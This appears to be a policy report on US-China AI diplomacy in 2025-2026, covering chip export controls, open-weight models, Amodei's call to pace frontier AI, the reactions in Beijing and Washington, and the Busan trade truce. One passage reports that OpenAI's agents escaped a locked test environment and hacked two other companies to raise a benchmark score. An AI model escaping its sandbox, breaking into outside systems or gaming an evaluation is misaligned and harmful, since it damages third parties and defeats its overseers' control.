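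The red lines that Triolo and these scholars describe mostly restrict how people use AI. They would not stop a company from training a better model, so they are much easier to accept than a ceiling, and a US president could agree to them in a political commitment. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* takes a free-market view and says negotiators should avoid binding commitments "at all costs", but it still supports crisis channels and voluntary norms. Opinion in the Senate didn't follow party lines. In May the Republican James Lankford told Semafor that he favoured talks on AI, while the Democrat Richard Blumenthal expected them to lead to intellectual property theft.

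Red lines require more trust than an exchange of methods, because each government has to believe that the other is respecting them. A rule against model theft would look one-sided in Beijing, since American labs have more worth stealing and American officials already accuse Chinese firms of stealing it. A rule on cyber operations would be awkward for both governments, because each would be promising to give up secret operations that it evidently values. CSIS describes strong evidence that Chinese state hackers have embedded themselves in American energy, water and communications networks, and quotes Trump's remark after the Beijing summit that "what they do, we do too".

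The record of earlier promises is poor. During Xi's state visit in 2015, the two governments pledged not to steal commercial secrets by hacking. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* cites that visit as an example of how agreements that sound good can be impossible to enforce. It also notes that China suspended military, law-enforcement and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022.

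In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren answer with the example of the two navies' maritime consultations. They argue that such talks can last if they are regular, narrow in scope and practically useful to both sides. China also suspended the maritime talks in 2022, but they resumed in 2024 and have continued since. An AI dialogue might therefore survive a serious dispute but be unavailable during its worst months.

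### Pressure first, agreement later

Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, wants an agreement that limits AI development, but in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* he advises Trump to create the conditions for a later agreement and not to seek one now. He argues that China won't accept or keep meaningful limits while it thinks it can catch up. His position is more cautious than the one MacCarthy and Schonander attribute to him, which is that the dialogue should aim for constraints on both countries.

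McGuire would confine the talks to safety and meanwhile close the gaps in the chip controls. These gaps include permitted purchases, smuggling, rented computing power and chips that China makes with American tools. He estimates that closing them could extend the US lead from eight months to 18 or 24. He argues that Chinese leaders would then have reason to welcome a deal that held American models back even modestly. They would also be more likely to comply, because they would fear that the United States could use its better models to catch them cheating. He doesn't explain how a better model would reveal what was running in a closed data centre.

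His plan needs almost no trust. At first it would also be popular in Congress, where many members want tighter controls. It would become harder later, when a president with a two-year lead had to ask those same members to accept limits on American companies. In Qian's interviews in Washington, nobody could say how large a lead would be enough, which suggests that a president might never make that request.

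Chinese officials would almost certainly see the plan as containment, judging by the reception of a similar argument. Anthropic's *2028*, published during the May summit, called for tighter controls and said that a larger American lead would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, treated the paper as advice on slowing China's AI and a rejection of dialogue. Triolo also criticised the paper, writing in a post quoted by Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* that describing Chinese progress as the product of theft and loopholes would make technical talks harder.

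McGuire's own evidence also suggests that Chinese strategists would probably be most suspicious of an agreement when China is weak, which is when he expects China to sign. He reports that leading Chinese military strategists see arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they blame Soviet concessions for contributing to the Soviet Union's decline. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI official, wrote in Townhall that when he mentioned American and Soviet nuclear coordination in Beijing, a Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

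McGuire would answer that the alternatives are worse, because relaxing the controls would mean relying on China's goodwill and waiting for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis would risk disaster. Beall also thinks the pressure is working, because the officials and advisers he met complained about American restrictions and then asked to discuss managing risk. But McGuire says that Beijing has long wanted a dialogue, so its willingness to talk is weak evidence for his theory. A Chinese offer to limit development would be much stronger evidence. None has appeared, but this counts less against his theory because the US lead is still nowhere near 18 months.

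He predicted that nuclear weapons would probably be the only military field where the two countries would willingly give up the advantages of AI. That already looks doubtful because Bessent announced the Shenzhen understanding six months later, though its loose wording may not require either military to give up anything.

### Whether chips can stay off the agenda

MacCarthy and Schonander, Sheehan, and McGuire all want to keep export controls out of the safety talks, for different reasons. McGuire wants Washington to be free to tighten them. MacCarthy and Schonander take no side on the controls but don't want safety talks to become another way of holding back Chinese models. Sheehan argues that making AI safe takes sustained effort, and that a government that did it only to obtain chips would do it badly. He says the Americans should walk away if chips are all that Chinese officials want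 to discuss.

Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations disagrees. According to Domino Theory, he calls the controls "an act of aggression" and would consider loosening them in exchange for a safety pact, since they haven't stopped China from building powerful AI. McGuire replies that they have slowed it considerably. Such a trade would also be hard to reverse, because China could quickly drop a safety rule after the United States had shipped chips it couldn't recall.

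Some Chinese officials may also prefer to keep chip controls separate from the AI talks. Xiao leaves the controls off her proposed agenda and asks only that governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting. If China traded safety measures for chips, Washington could threaten to cut off the chips whenever it disliked the measures, and Chinese regulators would seem to be working for a foreign government. Still, separation is worse for Beijing than for Washington, because the controls stay in force while the diplomats discuss other matters.

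So far the governments have kept chip controls separate from AI talks at summits. According to CSIS, US trade representative Jamieson Greer said chip controls were not discussed at the May meeting, where the leaders agreed to start the AI dialogue. The governments faced a harder test in November, when the Commerce Department did almost exactly what Xiao had warned against and tightened the rules on renting chips three days before the Shenzhen summit. Xi still met Trump and talked about AI safety. The new rules may have delayed the dialogue session expected later that month, but there is no public evidence that they did.

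Separation will be harder in the dialogue itself, because Bessent and He Lifeng also run the trade talks and because export controls now cover some of the models that safety experts would want to discuss. The June order against foreign use of Fable 5, which also covered Mythos, was an export control. The US government later lifted the restriction on Fable 5 but, as of July, still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users. American and Chinese experts can compare test methods under these rules, but they need an exception from the US government to run the same test on the same American model. If they move on to limits on compute, they can hardly avoid discussing who may buy chips.

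### Pressure on open-weight models

MacCarthy and Schonander warn that China would see American pressure on open-weight models as a covert way to hold back its AI industry. Nearly all of China's models are open, and Chinese companies publish them partly so that businesses at home and abroad will build on them. Such pressure would also contradict American policy. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan praised open models for their "geostrategic value", and the United States doesn't restrict its own.

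Chinese scholars already have this suspicion. Cai, for example, says that AI security should not become "an all-purpose justification" for treating open-source models and civilian AI as security threats. American actions in the summer of 2026 gave the suspicion some support. After the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, Bessent floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and China's commerce ministry accused Washington of double standards and "AI hegemonism". The Sinica Podcast describes reported plans to shut Chinese open-weight models out of the American market altogether. A US ban on a model would protect American developers from a cheaper rival but do little to stop criminals elsewhere from downloading it.

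Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* cites an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with bioweapons less reliably than American models. Users can also strip the safeguards from any open-weight model. MacCarthy and Schonander want experts from both countries to work together on safeguards that are harder to remove, but acknowledge that nobody has solved this problem. Until somebody does, their talks would offer little protection against the misuse that Bessent said the dialogue was meant to prevent.

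China may restrict its strongest models for its own reasons. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* reported in July that Beijing was moving towards requiring its most capable models to be closed and available only to approved users, because it feared that the United States could use them to attack Chinese networks. The internet regulator could adapt its existing reviews for this. If the United States set a similar threshold for its own open models, the two governments would be taking the kind of parallel action Sheehan describes, without either having to ask for it. If Washington demanded the rule first, Chinese officials who favoured it would have to persuade their colleagues that they weren't giving in to containment.

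## The September 2026 call for a speed limit on AI

In the summer of 2026, people who build the most capable American models began asking, vaguely at first, for a way to slow down. By September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed that the United States and China eventually agree on a speed limit. Chinese state media accused him of trying to hold China back, and Trump said that slowing down could let China win.

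### The requests of June and July

In June Anthropic published internal data on how quickly its models were improving. Semafor reported that Claude, Anthropic's family of models, was writing 80 percent of the company's code. It also reported that Anthropic thought recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train more capable successors with little human involvement, could be close. According to To Vima, the company wrote that being able to slow AI development worldwide would "likely be a good thing".

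Anthropic said a pause would hold only if the other leading labs took part and had a credible way to show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he didn't think the call was genuine. He also saw no chance of a slowdown, even leaving China aside, because Elon Musk would never agree to one.

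OpenAI took a similar position in July, after its own AI agents escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a test of hacking ability. OpenAI disclosed the accident on 21 July. Sam Altman, its chief executive and a leading advocate of faster AI, said the company had paused its training, then told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" while society prepared. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs' problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each might prefer that all of them slow down but none wants to be the only one.

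A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,171 signatures at one count and 1,324 by early August. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it. The signatories warned that automated AI research could produce results faster than people can understand or control them, and that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development.

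The letter called for the means to carry out a slowdown, but not for a slowdown itself, and it didn't mention China or chips. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague, and suggested this was because the Trump administration had spent two months restricting new models with few clear rules and had made OpenAI delay the full release of one. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Mowshowitz, quotes statements from Anthropic and OpenAI endorsing the letter, though OpenAI said only that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

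### What Amodei asked for

Amodei was much more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), a public letter published on 12 September. He wrote that AI had been advancing far faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. He was also alarmed by OpenAI's accident, and feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents that behaved just as badly might take over the internet. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Now he thought that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

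Amodei proposed three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so the evaluators could check whether it was keeping its promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law made such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible". Amodei defines pacing as taking enough time to make each model safe, with the evaluators confirming that labs had done so. It doesn't mean halting training.

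The third step, which concerns China, is the vaguest. Infobae's *CEO de Anthropic culpó a China de ser el “dilema más difícil”* (2026) describes it as a request that governments limit military uses of biology and the ability of AI systems to improve themselves. Amodei also raised the idea of a worldwide pause but thought agreement on one unlikely. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reports that he wanted a global standards body but admitted that giving it "real teeth" would be hard.

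In an interview broadcast the next day, he told CBS News that the most important long-term measure would be a limit on the speed of AI progress, but that the military incentives to keep going would make it hard to agree on. He said the two governments should at least promise not to use AI to develop biological weapons (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*). Both could make this promise easily, because both have joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which already forbids developing such weapons by any means. The convention has no inspection system, so a new promise would be as hard to check as the existing one.

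Amodei's position on chips follows from his rule that American labs' slowdown should be "limited by the lead" they have over authoritarian countries (quoted in Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). If they slow by more than that, he argues, Chinese projects will pull ahead, take the risks that American labs are avoiding, and perhaps become able to dominate democracies militarily. A longer lead would therefore let the labs slow down for longer.

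He therefore asks Washington to make the lead as long as possible. According to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, he wants it to sell China no powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment and to crack down on smuggling and on the use of data centres outside China. He also wants action against unauthorised distillation and better security at American labs.

He ties the slowdown to the controls because he wants an extra year or two, but by his own estimate the American lead is probably six to nine months. American labs can't gain that much time under his rule unless China also slows down or the lead grows. Anthropic said in its May paper that stopping smuggling and distillation might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, almost exactly the time he wants. So he can't drop the controls as a gesture to Beijing unless China accepts verifiable limits. In an earlier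 interview with ChinaTalk, he had already called the argument that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down "absolutely correct".

### How three kinds of limit would change the American lead

A hypothetical example shows why the choice of limit matters. Suppose the United States leads by 12 months and both countries double the capability of their best models every six months. If the best Chinese model scores 1, the best American model is two doublings ahead and scores 4. In general, a country with a lead of *L* months is 2^(*L*/*d*) times ahead when capability doubles every *d* months.

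| Rule | US and Chinese scores after 12 months | After 24 months | US lead after 24 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No agreement | 16 and 4 | 64 and 16 | 4 times, or 12 months |
| Speed limit: both double every 12 months | 8 and 2 | 16 and 4 | 4 times, or 24 months |
| Freeze: both stop where they are | 4 and 1 | 4 and 1 | 4 times, for as long as the freeze lasts |
| Ceiling at the present American level | 4 and 4 | 4 and 4 | None |

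The speed limit doubles the American lead in months but keeps the United States four times ahead, so neither country gains on the other. China reaches the present American level in 12 months under the ceiling, but under the freeze it does not reach that level while the agreement lasts.

A Chinese official could easily see the speed limit and the freeze as containment, since China would be signing an agreement that kept its rival four times ahead. An American might answer that China would also be four times behind without an agreement, as the first row shows, but that won't persuade leaders in Beijing who expect their labs to catch up. An American official would have as much reason to call the ceiling surrender. The United States would give up its whole lead within a year, and Chinese labs would not be held back until they had caught up. A higher ceiling would only postpone this. At a ceiling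 of 16, American labs would reach the limit after 12 months and Chinese labs after 24.

Amodei's rule can also be explained with these numbers. Suppose American labs slow to one doubling every 12 months while Chinese labs keep doubling every six. The Chinese labs catch up after 24 months, when both countries score 16. Without the slowdown, the American labs would have reached 16 after 12 months, so slowing down gives them 12 more months for safety work, which equals their initial lead.

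Timing also matters, because a speed limit preserves whatever ratio exists when it begins. If Washington first used chip controls to increase its lead from four times to 16 times and then proposed a speed limit, agreeing would mean China accepting the larger gap.

Chinese and American labs are unlikely to improve at the same rate, because their chip supplies are so unequal. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's May paper cites an estimate that Huawei's computing capacity, as a share of Nvidia's, will halve to 2 percent in 2027. If a chip shortage had already slowed Chinese labs to one doubling every 12 months, the speed limit in the table would not slow them further, but it would halve the American pace. Smuggling and distillation help Chinese labs improve faster. But distillation requires better American models to copy, so a slowdown in American labs would slow some Chinese labs too, with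 or without an agreement.

Recursive self-improvement would change the example most. If better models speed up research, the leader's doubling time shrinks first, and a fourfold lead might become fortyfold before China's own models began to speed up its research. China would then have a selfish reason to want a speed limit, because the limit would restrain the Americans just as their lead was widening.

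The example also reduces AI to a single score. In *The Race to What?* (2026), Bauschard asks which capabilities a country has to lead in, and how a small advantage in the best model would turn into military domination. He criticizes Amodei for neglecting factories, energy, engineers and the use of AI across the economy. A country four times ahead on a test isn't four times as strong, and Beijing might accept a gap in models if it expected to win in manufacturing. Finally, the example assumes that each government can measure the other's best model and detect cheating.

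### The replies from China

Chinese officials and state media responded within two days. On 14 September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only hamper global AI governance. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) presents his remarks as a response to the American executives' calls for a slowdown and to Amodei's warning about a Chinese advantage.

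The Chinese text of Guo's answer is narrower. According to the business news service Yicai, a reporter asked Guo about American companies that called China's AI a threat to the United States, and he criticised people who spread "threat narratives". Forlini cites his answer as evidence that Xi had rejected a slowdown, but Guo did not mention the speed of development.

Global Times had already gone further in a 13 September editorial, which called the letter a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China, according to WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The editorial also described a "silent AI Cold War" that was "hypocritical and short-sighted", as The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* reports. The editors objected to the order of Amodei's plan, in which the United States would first choke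 China's development to widen the gap and only then negotiate a slowdown. ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026) lists the three measures they singled out: the ban on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against distillation, and tighter security against model theft.

The editorial described the order of Amodei's plan fairly accurately, since he wants the lead to be as large as possible before and during any talks. Its complaint about security is much weaker, because a company that secures its own models deprives China of nothing it is entitled to.

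A later article in Global Times (2026) was less convincing. By then Trump had rejected a slowdown, and the experts it cited said that he and Amodei were both part of a broader American effort to contain China. If slowing AI down and speeding it up both count as containment, it is hard to see what any American could propose that these experts would accept. Yet the article ends with the telecom commentator Xiang Ligang calling for inclusive dialogue, common standards and practical cooperation.

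China Daily, another state newspaper, was sarcastic about the executives but friendlier to the subject. It called their statements a response to Chinese competition and said that a safety framework without China "is not quite global". It also urged the two countries to "cooperate where neither can manage the consequences alone" and welcomed the planned dialogue, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. China Daily didn't deny the risk, and state papers had no need to, because the Chinese government's own standards body had already warned that AI might go beyond human control.

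Some Chinese engineers were angrier than the diplomats. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* describes a widely shared blog post of 13 September by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek. Liu writes the low-level code that makes models run efficiently, and he expects AI to match him at this within a year. He keeps working because he thinks that if he stopped, other companies would build the same models and end his career anyway. The signatories of the July letter had described the same problem and wanted governments to solve it, whereas Liu wants the best AI to be open and cheap for everybody. He trusts neither OpenAI nor Anthropic to provide that, and he compared Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb first.

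ChinaTalk calls the comparison abhorrent but found that readers on Chinese technology forums overwhelmingly supported Liu, and some called Anthropic "techno-fascist". DeepSeek neither endorsed the post nor asked him to take it down. People who comment on a viral post are not a fair sample of Chinese engineers, and censors limit what they can write. Engineers' views still matter because they would have to carry out a speed limit inside Chinese labs, and they have closer contact with American researchers than almost anyone else in China.

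ChinaTalk's explanation is that many Chinese readers can't believe Amodei means what he says. Its writer once explained Amodei's view to a Chinese acquaintance who works closely with AI researchers: democracies should lead in AI because they are better than dictatorships, so the United States should restrict China's chips. The acquaintance was baffled and asked whether that was all. Analysts in Beijing tend to look for the real motive in company accounts and opinion polls. If ChinaTalk is right, a more sincere letter from Amodei wouldn't help much.

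### Trump's reply

Trump rejected the idea even more firmly. On 14 September he telephoned Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles and put the call on loudspeaker. "The whole thing is a hoax," Trump told the audience, adding that robots would not be taking over. Global Times quotes the remark. Forlini reports that Trump also said on the call that whatever "Dario" had said would not stop American progress. WYSO reports that Trump described the calls for a slowdown as a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States.

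He disliked the warnings, but he also had a strategic reason. He said the United States was leading and he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI wins". Bessent had made a similar point, saying that nothing else would matter if China took the lead, according to ABC Color.

Trump's fear applies to an American slowdown that China doesn't join, but not to a speed limit that both countries keep, which would preserve the American lead. Nor does it apply to Amodei's plan, which would end the slowdown before China could catch up. But if nobody could check what Chinese labs were doing, a shared speed limit might slow only American labs, so his suspicion had some basis.

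He was also wrong to suggest that only his enemies were worried. Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind chair Demis Hassabis all backed Amodei's call within two days, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Musk, who Giansiracusa had said would never slow down, posted that "Dario is right", though the post didn't commit his company to anything.

### Whether safety talk protects American firms

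Critics in both countries accused Amodei of using safety to protect his business. A company with the best model has much to gain from rules that stop others from catching up. Expensive safety checks hurt small rivals more than large ones. Amodei also requested exemptions from antitrust law so that competitors could agree on how fast to improve their products, which is something a cartel would want.

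The Chinese version of the charge is aimed mainly at American companies as a group. Xiang told Global Times that these companies wanted to protect closed models "under the guise of security" and make it harder for China to catch up. He thought outside evaluators would let a few American firms write the rules and shut out newcomers. Global Times pointed to a Pentagon agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million and Anthropic's $40 million gift to a group that campaigns for AI safeguards and tighter chip controls. People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) makes the same accusation in its headline. Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, told Forlini that the letter had come at a convenient time, as the gap between American and Chinese models was shrinking.

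American critics worry more about competition at home. The investor David Sacks was among those who questioned Amodei's motives in September. In October 2025, when he was the White House's adviser on AI, he had written on X that Anthropic was pursuing a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means getting regulators to serve a company's interests instead of the public's. Sacks used nearly the same words as the Chinese foreign ministry but for the opposite purpose, since he wanted fewer rules for American firms so that they could beat China.

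Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a more careful case. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous and is willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is genuine. But Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public, and telling investors that its potential market was worth $30 trillion. Karpf objects to letting such a company, or the industry as a whole, police itself. Shultz welcomes the outside evaluators but sees distillation as a commercial problem that Amodei presents as a threat to national security.

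The companies answered partly by pointing to what they had given up. In his September letter, Amodei acknowledged that people had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, and he promised to admit outside evaluators whether or not his rivals did. He added in a second letter, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that the company had often sacrificed revenue or part of its commercial lead. OpenAI also promised to admit evaluators. It had paused training of GPT-6 Astra for a little more than two weeks, and its largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold in mid-September. Altman said that the labs didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption or new laws before starting.

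Anthropic had answered a related suspicion in July, when it did not join other companies in signing a letter supporting open-weight models. According to Willison (2026), it said it had "never advocated for a ban" on such models, but called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation. In September, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported outside evaluators while insisting that open and closed models should both thrive and that a few companies shouldn't control the technology.

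These answers address the American charge better than the Chinese one. A company that invites outsiders in and delays its own products is making a real sacrifice. Musk's support is also some evidence against the American charge, since his lab isn't the leader and would be hurt by rules that fixed the present order. But all of these firms are American, so their agreement does nothing to reassure Beijing. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give labs time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He probably meant that for readers in Washington, but it also confirmed what readers in Beijing already suspected.

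A commercial motive wouldn't show that the danger was imaginary, and OpenAI's agents did break into other companies. The charge is a good reason not to let Amodei write the rules, but it is a poor reason to have no rules at all.

### The idea, the messenger or the chip controls

Beijing objected most loudly to the chip controls. All three measures that Global Times listed concerned chips, distillation or security, and none was a limit on the speed of AI. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told WYSO that, from Beijing's perspective, the obvious question was what cooperation on safety could look like while the United States restricted China's access to computing power. The July letter might have shown how Beijing would react to a speed limit without chip controls, but it was addressed only to the US government, so China never had to respond.

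The call was harder for China to accept because it came from Amodei. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci, a policy adviser, argues that China can't be expected to negotiate after Amodei has called it a "grave danger". He thinks the arguments for export controls may be sound but would prefer to stress what both countries stand to lose. A politer American might not have done much better, though. Altman told Fortune that a deal on AI safety could win Trump and Xi the Nobel Peace Prize, and Global Times attacked him along with the others.

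China might not accept a speed limit even without the chip controls, and no Chinese official has said it would. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Forlini that Xi sees AI as a once-in-a-lifetime chance to change the technological balance of power and will follow his own agenda. A speed limit would also keep China behind even if it could buy American chips freely, though more chips might help it narrow the gap before the limit began. Paul Triolo thought Xi wanted a serious dialogue on the safety of frontier models, but that any agreement was a long way off because the two countries hadn't yet settled which models to test or how.

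In Washington, Trump objected to the idea itself. He can't have rejected the plan because of its chip controls, since he had been readier than Amodei to sell chips to China. Personal dislike may have played some part, as Amodei had criticised him and supported Kamala Harris in 2024. But Altman, who was on much better terms with the White House, made the same request and had no more success. Trump's position has since shifted. In November he promised "joint guardrails" with Xi, and Amodei notes that a White House accord calls for steps similar to his proposal for outside evaluators.

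A change that made the proposal more acceptable to one government could therefore make it less acceptable to the other. If Amodei dropped the chip controls from it, Chinese editors would lose their best argument, but Trump would have more reason to fear that China would catch up during a slowdown. Tighter controls might ease that fear, but they would give Beijing more reason to call the plan containment.

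In his second letter, published on 30 November, Amodei again asked for coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls" and praised the incident channel agreed in Washington. He called a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable. Most of the letter is about principles for American legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. In September he had described the speed limit as something for the United States and China to agree on, but for now he is proposing it as American law.

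The forecaster Eli Lifland replied the next day that this couldn't work without China. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead is much shorter than that. Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It would resume developing AI and holding China back only if China insisted on racing. His plan reverses the order that Global Times complained about, so it would be harder for Beijing to dismiss as containment. But the United States would have to start using up its lead before China had promised anything, which is very close to what Trump had called a conspiracy.

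## Controls on chips and rare earths: the 2025 truce and the H200 sales

The two governments have already bargained over the chip controls that Beijing objected to in Amodei's plan. In October 2025 each suspended some new export controls in return for the other doing the same, and the arrangement has lasted more than a year. In December 2025 Washington agreed to let China buy Nvidia's H200, a much better AI chip than it had allowed before, but Beijing has kept most H200s out.

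### The terms agreed in Busan

The truce followed a month of escalation. On 29 September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued its Affiliates Rule. Exporters already needed a license to supply American technology to companies on the Entity List, a US blacklist. The new rule extended that requirement to any company at least half owned by listed companies. About 1,100 of the 3,400 names on the list were Chinese, according to The Sun Malaysia's *US expands export blacklist to include Chinese subsidiaries*. One analysis projected that the rule would reach thousands of unlisted subsidiaries. China's commerce ministry called the rule "extremely egregious".

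China already required export licenses for seven rare earths, metals used in the magnets of motors and missiles. On 9 October it extended its controls to more rare earths, battery materials, and some dealings between foreign companies. China refines 91 percent of the world's magnet rare earths, according to figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026), so American manufacturers had few other suppliers.

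Trump and Xi agreed on the truce in Busan on 30 October. Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China* lists the terms the White House published. China would suspend the October controls, issue general licenses for rare earths and several other minerals, end its investigations of American chip companies, and buy 25 million tons of soybeans a year through 2028. The United States would suspend the Affiliates Rule for a year and cut its tariffs by ten percentage points. In November China also suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, which it had imposed in 2024 after the Biden administration tightened chip controls.

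| Suspended measure | Government | First expiry date | Expiry date now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Affiliates Rule | United States | 9 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| October 2025 controls on rare earths and batteries | China | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony | China | 27 November 2026 | 27 January 2027 |

Bessent announced the first extension on 24 September 2026, during Xi's visit to Washington. Some weeks later, Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026) noted that BIS had not yet published a formal notice for the Affiliates Rule, though nothing suggests the rule is back in force. China extended its rare-earth suspension on 9 November and its minerals suspension on 24 November.

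These suspensions leave many controls in place. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund says in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that China still requires general export licenses and forbids sales to the American military. The United States also kept its restrictions on advanced chips and the machines that make them.

### Why the truce was acceptable

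The exchange looked equal, and each government could tell its public that both had suspended similar controls for about the same length of time. Jones Day's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule, China Pauses Rare Earth Export Controls* (2025) points out that one of China's suspended measures had its own provision on affiliates, similar in effect to the American one. The wider deal was less even, since China promised to buy crops for three years in return for one year of tariff relief.

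Both governments had also introduced these controls only weeks earlier, so neither was giving up a protection it had come to rely on. *Back to the Future*, a report the research firm Rhodium Group wrote a few months before Busan, distinguishes "foundational" controls, meant to hold back China's chip industry, from "transactional" ones, which Washington uses for bargaining. The Affiliates Rule was first planned as a foundational control, but Trump traded it away as if it were transactional. A limit on frontier models would affect what each government cares about most, so the ease of this swap is weak evidence of how readily they would accept one.

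Both sides also had leverage. China's licensing of rare earths had threatened factories around the world in the spring of 2025. According to The Business Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), it helped pressure Washington to back down in that year's trade war. Washington had its tariffs and could threaten to cut off thousands more Chinese companies. Each government could expect damage within weeks if the talks failed. Talks on a ceiling for AI would lack this urgency, because if they failed, the labs would keep training. The harm might come years later, in an accident whose timing nobody could predict.

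Compliance was easy to check when it meant suspending a published regulation, since anyone can look up whether BIS or the Chinese commerce ministry has done so. China's promise to license mineral exports was much harder to check. A Chinese official could delay an American buyer's application for magnets by ten weeks without changing any published rule, and the buyer couldn't tell whether the delay was deliberate or just slow processing.

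American officials complained repeatedly that magnets were arriving too slowly, and in early November 2026 Bessent urged He Lifeng to "fully and immediately" carry out China's commitments. A former senior official told The National that the Treasury and the White House were tracking these commitments, and that some in the government thought China had "overpromised and underdelivered". A limit on AI training would resemble the magnet licenses more than the suspended rules, because compliance would depend on what companies did inside their data centres.

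Either government could also back out easily. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) observed that Beijing could restore its minerals ban just by letting the suspension lapse. That made the truce low-risk to accept but hard to plan around. The latest extensions last only two months, and Mondaq advises companies to prepare for the Affiliates Rule to return.

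Easily reversible terms would work less well for AI than for minerals. China would regain most of the leverage it had before Busan if it restored its mineral controls. But if a limit on AI training lapsed for two months, a company could finish a new model, and restoring the limit would not take the model away.

### Washington's offer of the H200

Nvidia's H200 is a previous-generation AI chip. It is slower than the newer Blackwell chips but about six times as powerful as the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia designed for China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia has received orders from Chinese customers for H200 GPUs* (2026). Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200 and that the US government would receive 25 percent of the sales.

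BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set out the conditions in January. Officials had previously presumed they would refuse such exports, but would now consider each application case by case. The exporter must show that the sale won't delay chips for American customers. China may receive at most half as many of a given chip as have been sold to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list Chinese companies that will use the chips remotely.

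By May the Commerce Department had approved about ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Each could buy up to 75,000 chips, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, for a total of up to 750,000. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

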